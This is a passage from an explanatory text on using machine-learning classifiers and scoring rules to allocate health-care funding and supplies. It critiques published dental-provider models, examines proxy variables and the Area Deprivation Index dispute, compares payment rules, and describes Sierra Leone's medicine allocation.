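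Wingrove and colleagues suggest applying the method to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who provide a lot of primary care but whose field of work the Medicare files don't list. A review of 40 state workforce assessments found that 60 percent left these clinicians out, citing poor data. Classifying them would help areas that depend on them, but the study excluded them, so nobody yet knows how well the model would do. It also excluded doctors who treat only children, doctors who don't bill Medicare directly, and anyone who reported a different specialty from one year to the next. The last group probably contains some of the hardest cases, so performance on all doctors may be somewhat lower than the published scores.

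### Grouping counties without a target

An analyst who has no trusted labels can use clustering, which groups cases by similarity alone. In *American clusters* (2024), Bowser, Maurico and colleagues clustered 3,144 US counties using more than 650 variables on income, education, geography, health care and other conditions.

Bowser and colleagues grouped counties using k-means, which places each county in the group whose centre is closest. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, so they tried every number from 1 to 30 and measured how far counties lay from the centre of their group. That distance always shrinks as groups are added. They used a standard rule called the elbow method, which picks the point where adding another group stops reducing the distance by much, and got three groups.

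Life expectancy differed by only 2.6 years between the best and worst of the three groups (79.4 and 76.8 years). With six groups the gap was 4.8 years, and with fifty it was 9.0. Three groups summarised the data best but were a poor choice for finding the widest disparities. An earlier study by Murray and colleagues, which grouped Americans by race as well as county, found a gap of 20.7 years in 2001. County averages can't show such differences because they combine everyone who lives in a county.

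Splitting counties into more groups will nearly always show a wider gap, since small groups can be more extreme, so fifty groups are not automatically better than three. But the three groups are too broad for allocating money. The group with the lowest life expectancy contained 1,673 counties, or 53 percent of the total, so a grant for that whole group would treat the worst-off county in the country like hundreds of others that are close to average. An agency that cares about life expectancy could rank counties by it instead of clustering them.

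### What 94.1 percent accuracy means for California's dentists

The two dental papers do have a label to predict. Al-Batah, Alqaraleh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative performance of ensemble models in predicting dental provider types*, trained twelve kinds of model to separate safety-net dental providers from ordinary ones. Al-Batah, Alzboon and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Dental Care Providers Through Machine Learning with Features Ranking*, used the same data to study which features mattered. Both teams used a copy of California's 2018 file of dental services by provider from the data-sharing site Kaggle. The copy has 20 features and 24,300 rows, of which 4,602 carry the safety-net label, and 38.1 percent of the values are missing.

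The best model, a neural network, reached an accuracy of 94.1 percent in ten-fold cross-validation. Al-Batah and colleagues also included the natural comparison, a model they call "Constant" that labels every row ordinary. It scored 81.1 percent because 19,698 of the 24,300 rows are ordinary, but it found no safety-net providers.

Their results table gives the neural network a recall of 94.1 percent too, and they describe this as capturing "a large percentage of the actual positive instances". A reader would naturally conclude that it found 94 percent of safety-net providers. But the same column gives the constant model a recall of 81.1 percent, and that model found none. Recall equals accuracy for all twelve models, to the sixth decimal place. This happens when software calculates recall separately for ordinary and safety-net rows and then averages the two, weighting each by its number of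 rows:

weighted recall = (19,698 ÷ 24,300) × (ordinary rows correct ÷ 19,698) + (4,602 ÷ 24,300) × (safety-net rows correct ÷ 4,602)

The class sizes cancel, leaving all correct rows divided by all rows, which is accuracy. The constant model's precision confirms the explanation. It is 0.810617 for ordinary rows and zero for safety-net rows, which the model never predicts. Weighting the first figure by the share of ordinary rows gives 0.810617 × 0.810617 = 0.6571, which matches the precision in the table.

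Neither paper gives recall for safety-net rows alone, but the published averages contain enough information to reconstruct it:

1. An accuracy of 0.941193 on 24,300 rows means 22,871 correct labels and 1,429 errors.
2. Each error is either a safety-net row that the model missed or an ordinary row that it wrongly labelled safety-net. If it missed *m* rows, it raised 1,429 − *m* false alarms.
3. With *m* = 1,008 and 421 false alarms, the weighted precision is 0.939861 and the weighted F1 is 0.939622. These are the published figures to the last digit, and no other whole number reproduces both.
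4. The network therefore found 4,602 − 1,008 = 3,594 safety-net rows. Its recall was 3,594 ÷ 4,602, or 78.1 percent, and its precision was 3,594 ÷ (3,594 + 421), or 89.5 percent.

The same steps work for the other models. Everything in the table below except accuracy is a reconstruction.

| Model | Accuracy | Safety-net rows missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94.1% | 1,008 | 421 | 78% | 90% |
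| Gradient boosting | 93.2% | 1,390 | 260 | 70% | 93% |
| Random forest | 93.0% | 1,095 | 612 | 76% | 85% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 88.4% | 2,386 | 435 | 48% | 84% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.3% | 4,364 | 182 | 5% | 57% |
| Constant | 81.1% | 4,602 | 0 | 0% | none |

The neural network clearly learned something, since it made 69 percent fewer errors than the constant model. But the models differ widely in how many safety-net rows they miss, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Stochastic gradient descent, here a fairly simple model, is 88.4 percent accurate but misses more than half of the safety-net rows. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, is slightly more accurate than the random forest but misses 295 more safety-net rows. A state that wanted to avoid overlooking providers would prefer the random forest to gradient boosting.

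All of these figures come from a single threshold. The network's AUC of 0.975 suggests that it might identify many more safety-net rows at a lower threshold, with fairly few extra false alarms, but the papers don't report results at other thresholds.

### Other faults in the dental papers, and their repairs

Some faults are plain from the papers themselves. Others are only possible, because nobody has published the rerun that would settle them.

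| Fault | How certain it is | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores averaged over both classes | Shown | Report recall and precision for safety-net rows, next to the constant model |
| Random split of rows, though one dentist can fill several | Split described in the papers; inflated scores only possible | Keep all of a dentist's rows in the same part |
| Identity number used as a feature | Shown; any benefit to the scores uncertain | Use the number to split the data, then delete it |
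| Privacy codes used as features | Shown; failure on later data only possible | Retrain without them and compare |
| Median filled in for suppressed counts | Described in the papers; size of the effect unknown | Fill in low values and test several |
| Features "ranked" in reverse alphabetical order | Shown | Measure how much recall falls without each feature |
| One year of data | Shown; worse results in later years only possible | Test on a later year |
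| Label already on record | Shown | Apply the model where the label is missing or doubtful |
| No fairness measure and no trial allocation | Shown | Compare recall across regions and clinic sizes, and simulate the payments |

The California Department of Health Care Services file divides each dentist's work by age group, delivery system (fee-for-service or one of the managed-care plans) and type of provider. A dentist who treats both children and adults can fill two rows, and one who also works for a managed-care plan can fill more. The 24,300 rows that the papers call providers must therefore represent fewer than 24,300 dentists, and the models have had less variety to learn from than the row count suggests.

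One of the 20 features is the National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that each US clinician keeps for life. It doesn't describe the care a dentist provides, but it could help a model link a dentist's rows across the split. A decision tree, for example, can isolate a narrow range of numbers containing just one dentist. Al-Batah and colleagues added features one at a time, and their results hint at how much this mattered. When they added the identifier to four other features, the neural network's accuracy rose only from 83.9 to 84.0 percent. AdaBoost, another method based on combining simple models, gained 1.5 points, while a method that compares each row with its nearest neighbours lost 3.9, perhaps because such large numbers outweighed the other features.

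This is weak evidence that the identifier did little to help the best model. The final score could still be inflated, because a model with all 20 features has many more ways to match two rows from the same dentist. The 94.1 percent score might fall a lot or barely change if the data were split by dentist.

*Open Data Portal Walkthrough for Medi-Cal Dental Data* (Weinberg, 2018) explains the privacy codes in California's dental statistics. Code 1 means that officials blanked a number because it was below 11. Code 2 means that they blanked a second number so that nobody could work out the first by subtraction. If the provider file uses the same codes, as its column names suggest, the privacy-code features describe the state's publishing rules and give only indirect information about dentists.

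Yet the code attached to the number of annual-visit services has the highest information gain of any feature, meaning that knowing it reduces uncertainty about the label the most. It scores 0.073, ahead of delivery system at 0.045 and the number of treatment services at 0.030. If California changed its privacy rules, a model that relied on this code could change a dentist's label even though the dentist's work had stayed the same.

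The damage may be limited here, because the code was the last feature Al-Batah and colleagues added and raised the neural network's accuracy only from 93.6 to 94.1 percent. The number of annual-visit services, added just before it, raised gradient boosting's accuracy from 88.9 to 92.9 percent. Much of the signal thus seems to come from ordinary service counts, though these may partly reflect how clinics bill. Other privacy codes were already among the features, so a proper test would remove all the privacy codes at once.

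The features were mistakenly added in reverse alphabetical order, which the companion paper presents as a ranking from most to least important. It concludes from this ranking that treatment counts are the best predictors. The list starts with four columns whose names begin with TXMT, continues through RENDERING, PREV, EXAM, DELIVERY, CALENDAR and AGE, and ends with ADV. The first feature, the number of patients who had treatment, ranks ninth by information gain, the second scores zero, and the last scores highest. The ranking therefore does not support the paper's advice to policymakers about treatment counts.

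The models in the results table also don't seem to match the description of the method. The papers say that the researchers used SMOTE to balance the classes, but a single decision tree and logistic regression both have exactly the same accuracy, precision and F1 as the constant model, which means that they labelled every row ordinary. Training on balanced classes would normally prevent that. It is also odd for a single tree to learn nothing when a forest of trees does well, so a configuration error seems more likely than the papers' explanation that these models are too simple. The first paper also says that a selection step reduced the features to 12, but its results come from all 20. These discrepancies don't show which settings the researchers used, but publishing the code would.

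Testing on later data would be easy because the California Department of Health Care Services has published the same file for every year from 2018 to 2024. Many dentists in the 2018 file will appear again in 2019, so analysts would still need to train and test on different dentists. They could train on the 2018 rows of half the dentists and test on the 2019 rows of the other half, much as Wingrove and colleagues did with physicians. A fall in recall between the two years would help the state estimate how often to retrain the model.

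It is harder to find a use for the classifier. California already records which rows belong to safety-net clinics, and Weinberg's guide shows a separate state list of these clinics with their addresses, so even a perfect model would only reproduce a column officials already have. Every dentist in the file also treats patients from the state's low-income programme, so a dentist outside a safety-net clinic may see more poor children than a dentist at one.

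The model's false positives could be more useful than its correct predictions. The neural network classifies about 421 rows as safety-net even though they lack that label. Some may belong to private dentists who serve many low-income patients and get no extra support for it. State officials could check a sample of these rows against patient numbers and local shortages of dentists, and they would learn more from this than from raising the model's accuracy by another percentage point.

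Neither paper allocates resources or compares errors between groups of providers, although Al-Batah and colleagues write that their research "supports more equitable resource allocation". The file alone allows little comparison between groups because it has no columns for a dentist's location or for patients' race or income. Analysts would have to link it to other records to find out whether the 1,008 missed rows are spread evenly across the state or concentrated in the counties with the fewest dentists.

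## Finding proxy variables among the inputs

A proxy variable is a measured quantity that stands in for another, as a postcode often does for poverty. Analysts choose some proxies deliberately because nobody has recorded the thing they want. Others enter a model unnoticed because a column's values depend on something that isn't clear from its name. For example, the number of fillings in a dentist's claims depends on how many teeth the dentist filled and on whether the insurer required a list of them before paying. A classifier uses any pattern that helps it reproduce the training labels. In provider data, the misleading patterns mostly come from how providers get paid, how thoroughly they keep records, which values are missing and where the providers are.

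### Per-visit payment in California's dental clinics

In its fee-for-service programme, California pays ordinary dentists for each procedure, so their claims list every one. It generally pays safety-net clinics a fixed rate per visit. At a 2017 meeting, Jennifer Kent of the California Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) said these clinics' dental claims had "no actual service data", according to a follow-up note from DHCS (2017). A clinic representative replied that the clinics had the details. In 2016, 483 safety-net clinics saw 362,000 patients aged up to 20, or 14.6 percent of those with a dental visit under fee-for-service.

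DHCS's *Provider Bulletin* (2024) tells clinics to bill under a single per-visit code and to list the procedures on a separate informational line. Clinics get the same rate whatever they list, so they have less reason than private dentists to list everything. DHCS was still reminding clinics to include these lines in July 2026 (*Addendum to Changes to Reimbursement of State-Only Services*, 2026). A safety-net dentist may therefore appear to see many patients and do little for them.

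Two clinics that give the same care could record different numbers of visits, depending on how they schedule it. In DHCS's *Safety Net Clinics Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a clinic asks whether it may book dental exams and cleanings as separate appointments. The state answers that clinics should follow its guidelines and document any exceptions.

Some billing fields would reveal the safety-net label outright, which is a form of leakage. According to DHCS's *Safety Net Clinic Dental Policy Clarification Training* (2024), private dentists must ask the state's permission before giving certain treatments, but safety-net clinics don't have to. A feature that counted these requests would be zero for every safety-net clinic.

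Billing may also explain part of the dental classifier's success, including the jump in one model's accuracy when the researchers added the number of annual-visit services. If many safety-net claims in 2018 listed a visit but no procedures, a model could infer how the state had paid a dentist by comparing the visit count with the counts of exams and treatments. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the classifier would be poor at finding private dentists who treat many poor children, because they bill by the procedure like other private dentists. Its false positives would also be less promising leads, since many might be dentists with unusual billing.

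A model that relies on billing can also fail when payment rules change. According to DHCS's *Provider Bulletin* (2026), California planned to start paying these clinics by the procedure in July 2026 for members who don't qualify for full federal coverage. A state law signed in June postponed the change to 1 July 2027. After the change, some clinics will probably list many more procedures on their claims, even if their dentists do the same work as before.

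### Record-keeping that looks like need

A provider with more staff can record its patients' illnesses more fully, which makes the patients look sicker even if no one is trying to influence a payment. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have at least two chronic illnesses. The first employs someone to read the doctors' notes and enter every diagnosis, and its records show 280 of the 300. At the second, doctors enter diagnoses themselves between appointments, and the records show 180. A classifier that counts recorded illnesses would rank the first clinic as much needier, although the second has equally sick patients and fewer staff.

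Between 2017 and 2021, California's dental programme paid dentists in some counties to assess young children's risk of tooth decay. Orzol, Felland and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Dental Transformation Initiative*, report that dentists had to opt in and complete training, and that no more than 40 percent of active dentists ever took part. About a quarter of eligible children got an assessment. If an analyst used the number of high-risk children on a dentist's list to measure need, most dentists would score zero because they had never joined the scheme. The number could help compare dentists who took part, since children whose earlier claims suggested a high risk were more likely to get an assessment, but it could not be used to compare participants with other dentists.

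Safety-net clinics also had to opt in and use a special claims form to get credit for preventive care under another part of the initiative. Clinics that did so may have left fuller records than the rest. Those with administrative staff to spare could probably manage the extra form more easily, so detailed claims from those years may partly indicate how well staffed a clinic was.

Analysts can reduce this problem by using measures that depend less on who does the paperwork. If two clinics' patients have similar blood sugar results but one clinic records twice as much diabetes, the clinics probably differ in how they record it. Test results have a similar weakness, though, because a clinic has none for patients it never tested.

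### Missing values

Blanks in published data can also carry information. Privacy rules require low counts to be hidden, so a blank often means that a clinic is small or sees few patients of a certain kind. California also flags percentages based on fewer than 30 people as unstable. In Weinberg's example of 18 children, one more visit raises the share who saw a dentist from 61 to 67 percent. The warning is sensible, but deleting every flagged row removes mostly small places from the data.

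Area data can also have missing values. *Neighborhood Deprivation and Days Spent at Home After Fall-Related Hip Fracture* used a US deprivation index that has no value for extremely sparsely populated areas, or for areas where more than 33 percent of residents live in group quarters, such as nursing homes or prisons. The researchers excluded patients from these areas. This was reasonable in a study of recovery from hip fractures, but doing the same in a funding model could exclude a remote clinic with no other doctor nearby.

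Some analysts add a column that marks which values are missing. This often improves accuracy, but its effect on small clinics depends on the training labels. If officials rarely gave small clinics the safety-net label, the model will associate blanks with ordinary providers and rarely give small clinics the label either. A state that builds its own classifier can avoid part of the problem by training on its original counts, since it only needs to hide low counts when it publishes them.

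### Shortage areas and the patients in them

Location is available for almost every provider, so a model might use it as an input. For example, it might give extra weight to clinics in a Health Professional Shortage Area, the federal designation for places with too few clinicians. But the people who live around a clinic may differ from those it treats.

Vichare, Luo and Bodas (2025), in *Do Primary Care Providers’ Medicaid Panels Represent the Communities They Serve?*, measured that difference for 372,320 primary care providers in 44 states, using 2019 Medicaid claims. They divided each group's share of a provider's Medicaid patients by its share of the county's Medicaid enrollees. If Hispanic people make up 20 percent of a county's Medicaid enrollees but 10 percent of a provider's Medicaid patients, the provider's ratio for that group is 0.5.

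The average ratio was 1.28 for White enrollees, 0.98 for Black enrollees and 0.82 for Hispanic enrollees. The Hispanic ratio was 0.84 in shortage areas and 0.82 elsewhere, so the shortage-area designation barely indicated whether a provider's patients included the county's Hispanic enrollees. Practice type was much more informative. The Hispanic ratio was above 1 at community health centers in every kind of area, but ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 at other practices.

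Hispanic enrollees were underrepresented mainly in urban areas. Their ratios in the paper's table are 1.02 in rural shortage areas and 1.03 in other rural areas, although the abstract describes them as underrepresented in rural areas too. Age may explain some of the gap. The Hispanic ratio was 1.17 for paediatricians and 0.66 for internists, who treat adults, but the study compared both with county enrollees of all ages. Since many Hispanic enrollees are children, an internist could have a low ratio without turning anyone away.

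The shortage designation is also related to race in a way programme managers might not expect. On average, Medicaid patients of providers in shortage areas were 67.7 percent White and 10.1 percent Hispanic, compared with 50.7 and 20.2 percent elsewhere. Giving providers extra points for being in a shortage area would therefore tend to favour those with a higher share of White patients. This may be justified where doctors really are scarce, but an agency that wants to improve Hispanic patients' access to care would need another measure as well.

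### The dispute over the Area Deprivation Index

A deprivation index gives more detail than a yes-or-no designation because it combines several census measures into one score. The Area Deprivation Index uses 17 measures of income, housing, education and employment. The University of Wisconsin publishes it on the Neighborhood Atlas website, which ranks areas of about 600 to 3,000 people from least to most deprived. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* (Petterson, 2023) describes how Medicare added the index to the Medicare Shared Savings Program, one of its payment programmes. Under a change for 2023, groups of providers could get larger advance payments if more of their patients lived in areas at or above the index's 85th percentile.

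The dispute is about standardising the index's measures, which means subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation to put dollars and percentages on the same scale. The index multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from a 2003 paper by Singh, who calculated them for standardised measures. Petterson calculated the index with and without standardisation. The version without it had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published rankings, compared with 0.72 for the standardised version.

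The table shows what skipping the step does to six of the 17 measures. Each value is that measure's own 85th percentile for deprivation.

| Measure | Value | Weight | Value × weight | Share of score, not standardised | Share of score, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 | −0.0688 | −6,659.84 | 64.1% | 4.5% |
| Median income | $36,854 | −0.0977 | −3,600.64 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
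| Median mortgage payment | $985 | −0.0770 | −75.84 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Median rent | $692 | −0.0781 | −54.05 | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| People below the poverty line | 0.21 | 0.0977 | 0.02 | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Unemployed | 0.11 | 0.0806 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 5.2% |

If the inputs aren't standardised, home values and income make up 98.8 percent of the score. With these weights, a rise in an area's poverty rate from zero to 100 percent would change its score only as much as a $1.42 fall in its median home value (0.0977 ÷ 0.0688).

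An index that mostly measures home values makes poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities look well off. Critics found that no area in Washington, DC, would reach Medicare's cut-off, and almost none in New York City. The census also records home values only for owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive homes can make an area with many poor tenants look well off. In the tenth of areas with the fewest homeowners, the average poverty rate was 21 percent, but home values averaged $349,701, above the national average of $290,545.

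The Wisconsin researchers replied that their critics were offering "opinions without a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution", and pointed to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles. The index's success in those studies is weak evidence that its weights are right, because an index based mostly on home values would also correlate with health. A new version in July 2023 adjusted for small samples, but its correlation with home values was still −0.94.

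The demand for a tested alternative was fairer, and one now exists. Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, standardised the measures, recalculated the weights and updated some definitions, such as what counts as a low income. In 26.2 percent of areas, their scores differed from the published ones by at least 20 points out of 100. Relative to rural areas, urban areas in New York State scored 22.5 points lower on the published index than on the corrected one.

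The corrected index was also more closely related to life expectancy, but only in the roughly 22 percent of compared census tracts where the two versions differed by 20 points or more. Even there, it explained only about 6 percentage points more of the variation. Phillips and Rehkopf had publicly criticised the original index before they helped to build its replacement, so a test by other researchers would be useful. But the original error is arithmetical, and Petterson's near-perfect reconstruction is strong evidence for it. In January 2026, Gladish and colleagues wrote that the published index was still uncorrected and warned that it could misdirect money as deprivation indices enter federal payment models.

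The rules that Petterson describes limit the harm in Medicare's programme, because patients with Medicaid or a low-income drug subsidy also count towards the larger payments, wherever they live. The people most likely to be overlooked are those in expensive cities who are poor, or nearly poor, and have neither benefit.

An analyst building a classifier can avoid this problem by using separate census measures instead of a ready-made index. It also helps to average these measures over patients' home addresses, because a clinic in an expensive city centre may mainly treat people who travel in from poorer districts.

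### Race and income as inputs

Since so many features are related to race, people disagree about whether a model should include race itself.

The case for leaving race out is partly legal. US courts allow governments to treat people differently by race only for a compelling reason and through narrowly drawn means, so a funding formula that includes race could easily face a lawsuit. Opponents also worry that a correction for race can harm the people it is applied to. Until 2021, the standard US equations for estimating kidney function showed healthier kidneys for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test results, which could delay their referral for a transplant. A task force of kidney specialists then recommended an equation without race. Data on race are also often poor. In the Medicaid study, race or ethnicity was missing for an average of 14.4 percent of patients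 on panels in shortage areas and 11.2 percent elsewhere.

Supporters of including race reply that leaving it out doesn't make a model neutral, since the care-management algorithm that favoured White patients did not use race. They also argue that including race can correct for worse data on some groups. Suppose two clinics' records each show high blood pressure in 20 percent of adults. The first clinic mostly treats White patients and has found every case. The second mostly treats Black patients, who have had fewer checks, and its true rate is 30 percent. A model that uses only the records must give both clinics the same estimate, perhaps 25 percent. A model that also uses race can learn to estimate 20 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second.

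This correction works only if the model learns from a trustworthy measure of need, such as a survey that takes everyone's blood pressure. If the target is past use of care, including race can make the estimates worse. This would have happened in England's updated formula if the developers hadn't set the negative weights for some ethnic minorities to zero. An agency should therefore choose a target before deciding whether to include race. It can also look for a feature that directly records the cause of the bad data. In the blood pressure example, the share of patients who had a check might correct the estimate nearly as well as race, with less legal risk.

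Income raises fewer legal objections, and Medicare's hospital formula already counts low-income patients. But income is hard to measure because claims rarely include it. Analysts often use Medicaid enrolment instead, which misses uninsured people, or an area index, which can miss poor tenants in expensive cities.

An agency that excludes race and income from its model still needs data on them to check whether the remaining features act as proxies.

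### Four tests for proxies

Suppose a state has 400 clinics, enough money to fund 60 of them, and a classifier to choose which ones. The state's analysts can run the first two tests at their desks, but the others need information from outside the model.

1. **Predict the protected attribute.** Analysts train a second model on the same features, but with a new target, such as whether most of a clinic's patients are Hispanic. An AUC near 0.5 on clinics outside the training data suggests that the features reveal little about ethnicity. An AUC of 0.9 means that deleting the ethnicity column has hardly hidden it. A high score doesn't prove that the classifier treats anyone unfairly, because some revealing features are legitimate. Spending on Spanish interpreters, for example, is a real cost of care.

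2. **Remove a feature and see which clinics change label.** Analysts can permute the feature, which means shuffling its values among the clinics, and run the existing model again. This is quick, but it can create impossible clinics, such as a remote one with city-centre rents. They can also drop the feature and retrain the model, which takes longer. Related features can replace one another, so it is best to remove them together, for example every column that depends on how a clinic bills. Suppose that dropping an area index replaces 12 of the 60 funded clinics and barely changes the model's accuracy. If 10 of the 12 new clinics are in expensive cities, the index was probably acting as a measure of house prices.

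3. **Compare clinics with equal need but different billing.** The measure of need has to come from outside the claims, such as school dental checks. Analysts could find 20 pairs of clinics whose local children have similar rates of untreated decay, with one clinic in each pair billing per visit and the other per procedure. If the per-visit clinic has the lower score in 17 or more pairs, billing is a likely cause, since chance alone would produce that result only about once in 800 tries. California's planned change in July 2027 offers another comparison. Analysts could score the same clinics on records from just before and just after it, and a sudden jump would mostly reflect billing, because patients' teeth don't change overnight.

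4. **Ask clinic staff what a field records.** Useful questions include who fills it in, when they leave it blank and whether any payment depends on it. Reviewers can then compare a few dozen patient charts with the matching claims. In California this should be practical, because DHCS requires safety-net clinics to record each service in the patient's chart and keep it for ten years.

The fourth test can settle questions that the claims alone can't. If a clinic's claims show 500 visits and no fillings, its dentists may have filled no teeth, or its billing staff may not have listed the fillings. An analyst can't tell which from the claims, but the clinic's billing clerk probably knows.

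## Turning labels into funding and supplies

After a classifier scores every clinic, the agency has to decide how much money, medicine or scrutiny to give clinics with each score. Two agencies with identical scores and budgets can treat the same clinic very differently if they use different payment rules. The choice of rule matters most for small clinics, because their scores vary a lot by chance.

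### Four ways to pay on a score

Suppose a state has $300,000 for five clinics of equal size, and each clinic's score is its percentage of low-income patients. The state could set a threshold of 50 and divide the money equally among clinics that score at least that much. It could set tiers, such as $120,000 for a score of 70 or more and $60,000 for a score from 40 to 69. It could also pay in proportion to the score, at about $1,154 a point if the five scores total 260.

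The fourth option is optimisation, which uses an estimate of what the money would achieve at each clinic. In this invented example, the state expects $1,000 to pay for 6 extra visits by low-income patients at clinic A, 12 at B, 9 at C, 10 at D and 4 at E. Clinic B can use at most $40,000, and each of the others can use up to $120,000. The optimiser funds the clinic with the most extra visits per $1,000 up to its limit, then the next, until the money runs out.

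| Clinic | Score | Threshold | Tiers | Proportional | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $92,000 | $20,000 |
| B | 60 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $69,000 | $40,000 |
| C | 51 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $59,000 | $120,000 |
| D | 49 | $0 | $60,000 | $57,000 | $120,000 |
| E | 20 | $0 | $0 | $23,000 | $0 |
| Extra visits | | 1,980 | 2,340 | 2,220 | 2,880 |

Clinic D scores two points lower than clinic C, so it receives $100,000 less under the threshold and about $2,300 less under proportional payment. Under tiers, C and D receive the same amount, but a clinic whose score falls from 70 to 69 loses $60,000. Proportional payment avoids such sudden drops, but $23,000 goes to clinic E, where most patients are not poor. The state could avoid that by paying only for points above a floor of, say, 30.

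The optimised plan pays for the most visits, but it gives clinic A, which has the poorest patients, only $20,000. The state can set a minimum of $100,000 for A. The extra $80,000 would come from C, and the total would fall by 240 visits to 2,640, still more than under the other three rules. Officials can then decide whether the guarantee is worth the lost visits.

All of this depends on the estimates of visits per $1,000, and few agencies have good ones. A more elaborate model may not help much. *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation* (van de Klundert, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for family planning in a low-income country and for kidney allocation in a high-income one. In both cases, the least explainable models were hardly more effective or equitable than models that people could follow. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they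 are a good reason to try a simple model first.

### Small clinics near a cut-off

Suppose a state gives clinics extra money if at least 50 percent of their patients have low incomes. One clinic's long-run share is 55 percent, so it deserves the money. But the state judges it on one year's records, and chance affects who visits in a year.

If the clinic has 40 patients on record, the expected number with low incomes is 22, with a standard deviation of about 3. About 21 percent of the time, the count falls below 20 and the clinic loses its payment. If the rule requires more than 50 percent, so that exactly 20 patients is too few, the clinic fails about 32 percent of the time. A clinic with the same true rate and 4,000 patients would fail fewer than one in a billion yearly checks.

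Small clinics that don't deserve the money benefit from the same luck. One with 40 patients and a true rate of 45 percent has about a 32 percent chance of passing. These errors may roughly cancel out in the state's budget, but that doesn't help the patients of a clinic that has lost its payment. Over five years, the deserving clinic would have about a 70 percent chance of losing its money at least once, so hiring a permanent nurse would be a risk for its manager.

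Pooling three years of records gives the small clinic 120 patients and cuts its chance of failing to about 12 percent, but the state then takes longer to notice real changes, such as a factory closure that leaves many local families poor.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which blends each clinic's own rate with the average for a group of clinics:

estimate = *w* × clinic's own rate + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

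Here *n* is the clinic's number of patients, and analysts calculate *k* from how much clinics' true rates vary. If the true rates are similar, *k* is large and every estimate stays close to the average. Suppose the group average is 40 percent and the true rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, which makes *k* about 40. If both clinics record a rate of 55 percent, the one with 4,000 patients gets an estimate of 54.9 percent, while the one with 40 patients gets 47.5 percent, halfway between its own rate and the average.

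Shrinkage halves the average squared error for clinics with 40 patients, so the estimates are better overall. But it puts small clinics that really are unusual at a disadvantage. To reach an estimate of 50 percent, a 40-patient clinic now needs 24 low-income patients instead of 20. The deserving clinic falls short of 50 percent about 68 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent before shrinkage.

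The estimate depends heavily on which group's average is used. If this is a rural clinic and similar rural clinics average 52 percent, the same records and the same *k* give an estimate of 53.5 percent, and the clinic passes. Analysts should shrink each clinic's estimate towards the average of clinics that resemble it in ways that matter for poverty, and check what happens to clinics that fit no group well.

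An agency that worries more about wrongly refusing small clinics than about overpaying can set a lower cutoff for them. It might refuse a 40-patient clinic only if 14 or fewer of its patients have low incomes. The deserving clinic would then be refused about 1 percent of the time, but a clinic with a true rate of 40 percent would be accepted about two times in three. Paying in proportion to the score also limits the effect of errors, because a 5-point error in a score of 55 changes the payment by about a tenth instead of removing it.

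### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government has used machine learning to allocate supplies nationally, and researchers have measured the results. The government offers free care to pregnant women and to children under five, but some clinics have had too much of a medicine while others ran out. Every three months, officials must divide a limited national stock among more than 1,000 health facilities. They used to do this with a spreadsheet, based mainly on each facility's average demand over the previous three months.

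*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the replacement. Its data were monthly records of eight essential medicines at 1,040 facilities from March 2019 to January 2022. On average, 40 percent of a facility's records were missing or unreliable. The researchers deleted records whose stock figures didn't add up, records that were all zeros, and very large outliers, which probably came from staff counting doses instead of vials.

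A separate forecast for each medicine at each facility would have relied on at most 34 months of data, and often far less. The team instead trained one random forest on all facilities and medicines together, an approach called multi-task learning. For example, if demand for a malaria medicine rises in the rainy season at 300 well-documented facilities, the model can predict a similar rise at a facility with only six months of usable data.

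The forecasts then go to an optimiser, which looks for the allocation with the smallest expected shortfall:

shortfall = sum over all facilities of max(demand − allocation, 0)

The total allocated can't exceed the national stock. Demand isn't known in advance, so the optimiser treats the forecast from each tree in the forest as one possible level of demand and minimises the average shortfall across these forecasts.

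Chung and colleagues also changed how the model learns. Ordinary training penalises equal forecasting errors equally at every facility, but some errors don't affect the allocation. Suppose one facility has 500 doses and will need 100. A forecast of 150 does no harm, because the facility needs no delivery either way. Another facility has 10 doses and will also need 100. If its forecast is 60, it may receive only 50 more, and 40 patients may go without.

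To reflect this, the researchers multiplied each training error by a weight:

training loss = sum of |weight| × |forecast demand − actual demand|

The weight is large where a small change in the forecast would change the allocation and so the shortfall, and close to zero where it wouldn't. This approach is called decision-aware learning. Earlier methods required solving the allocation problem again at every training step, and those the team tried did not scale to this much data. Calculating the weights requires solving the allocation problem only once, and analysts can use them with most kinds of model.

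In a simulation on the final month of records, the new method left an average of 1.3 percent of demand unmet across the eight medicines, compared with 15 percent for the spreadsheet. The test could use only the 4,920 of 8,320 possible facility records that passed the checks, so it was least informative about the clinics with the worst records. Recorded demand can also be lower than actual demand, because a clinic can't dispense a medicine it has run out of.

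The formula doesn't address fairness either. If two clinics need 80 and 60 doses and there are 100 to share, giving them 80 and 20 leaves the same total shortfall as giving them 57 and 43. An agency that prefers the second division has to add a rule to the optimiser.

Learning across facilities raised another equity problem, because the clinics with the least data are often the poorest, and patterns learned from better-off places may not fit them. *Behind the Paper*, by the later study's first author, describes how the team added a population-based estimate of demand for places with poor data. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, the researchers used satellite images of vegetation to help find where people live, and travel times to work out which facility they would use. Census data on women and children then gave a baseline for how much medicine each facility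 should need.

The technique, known as a catalytic prior, in effect adds artificial records from a simple model to the real ones. The less good data a clinic has, the more the artificial records influence its estimate. This is a form of shrinkage that pulls a poorly documented clinic's estimate towards one for its local population instead of towards the average clinic.

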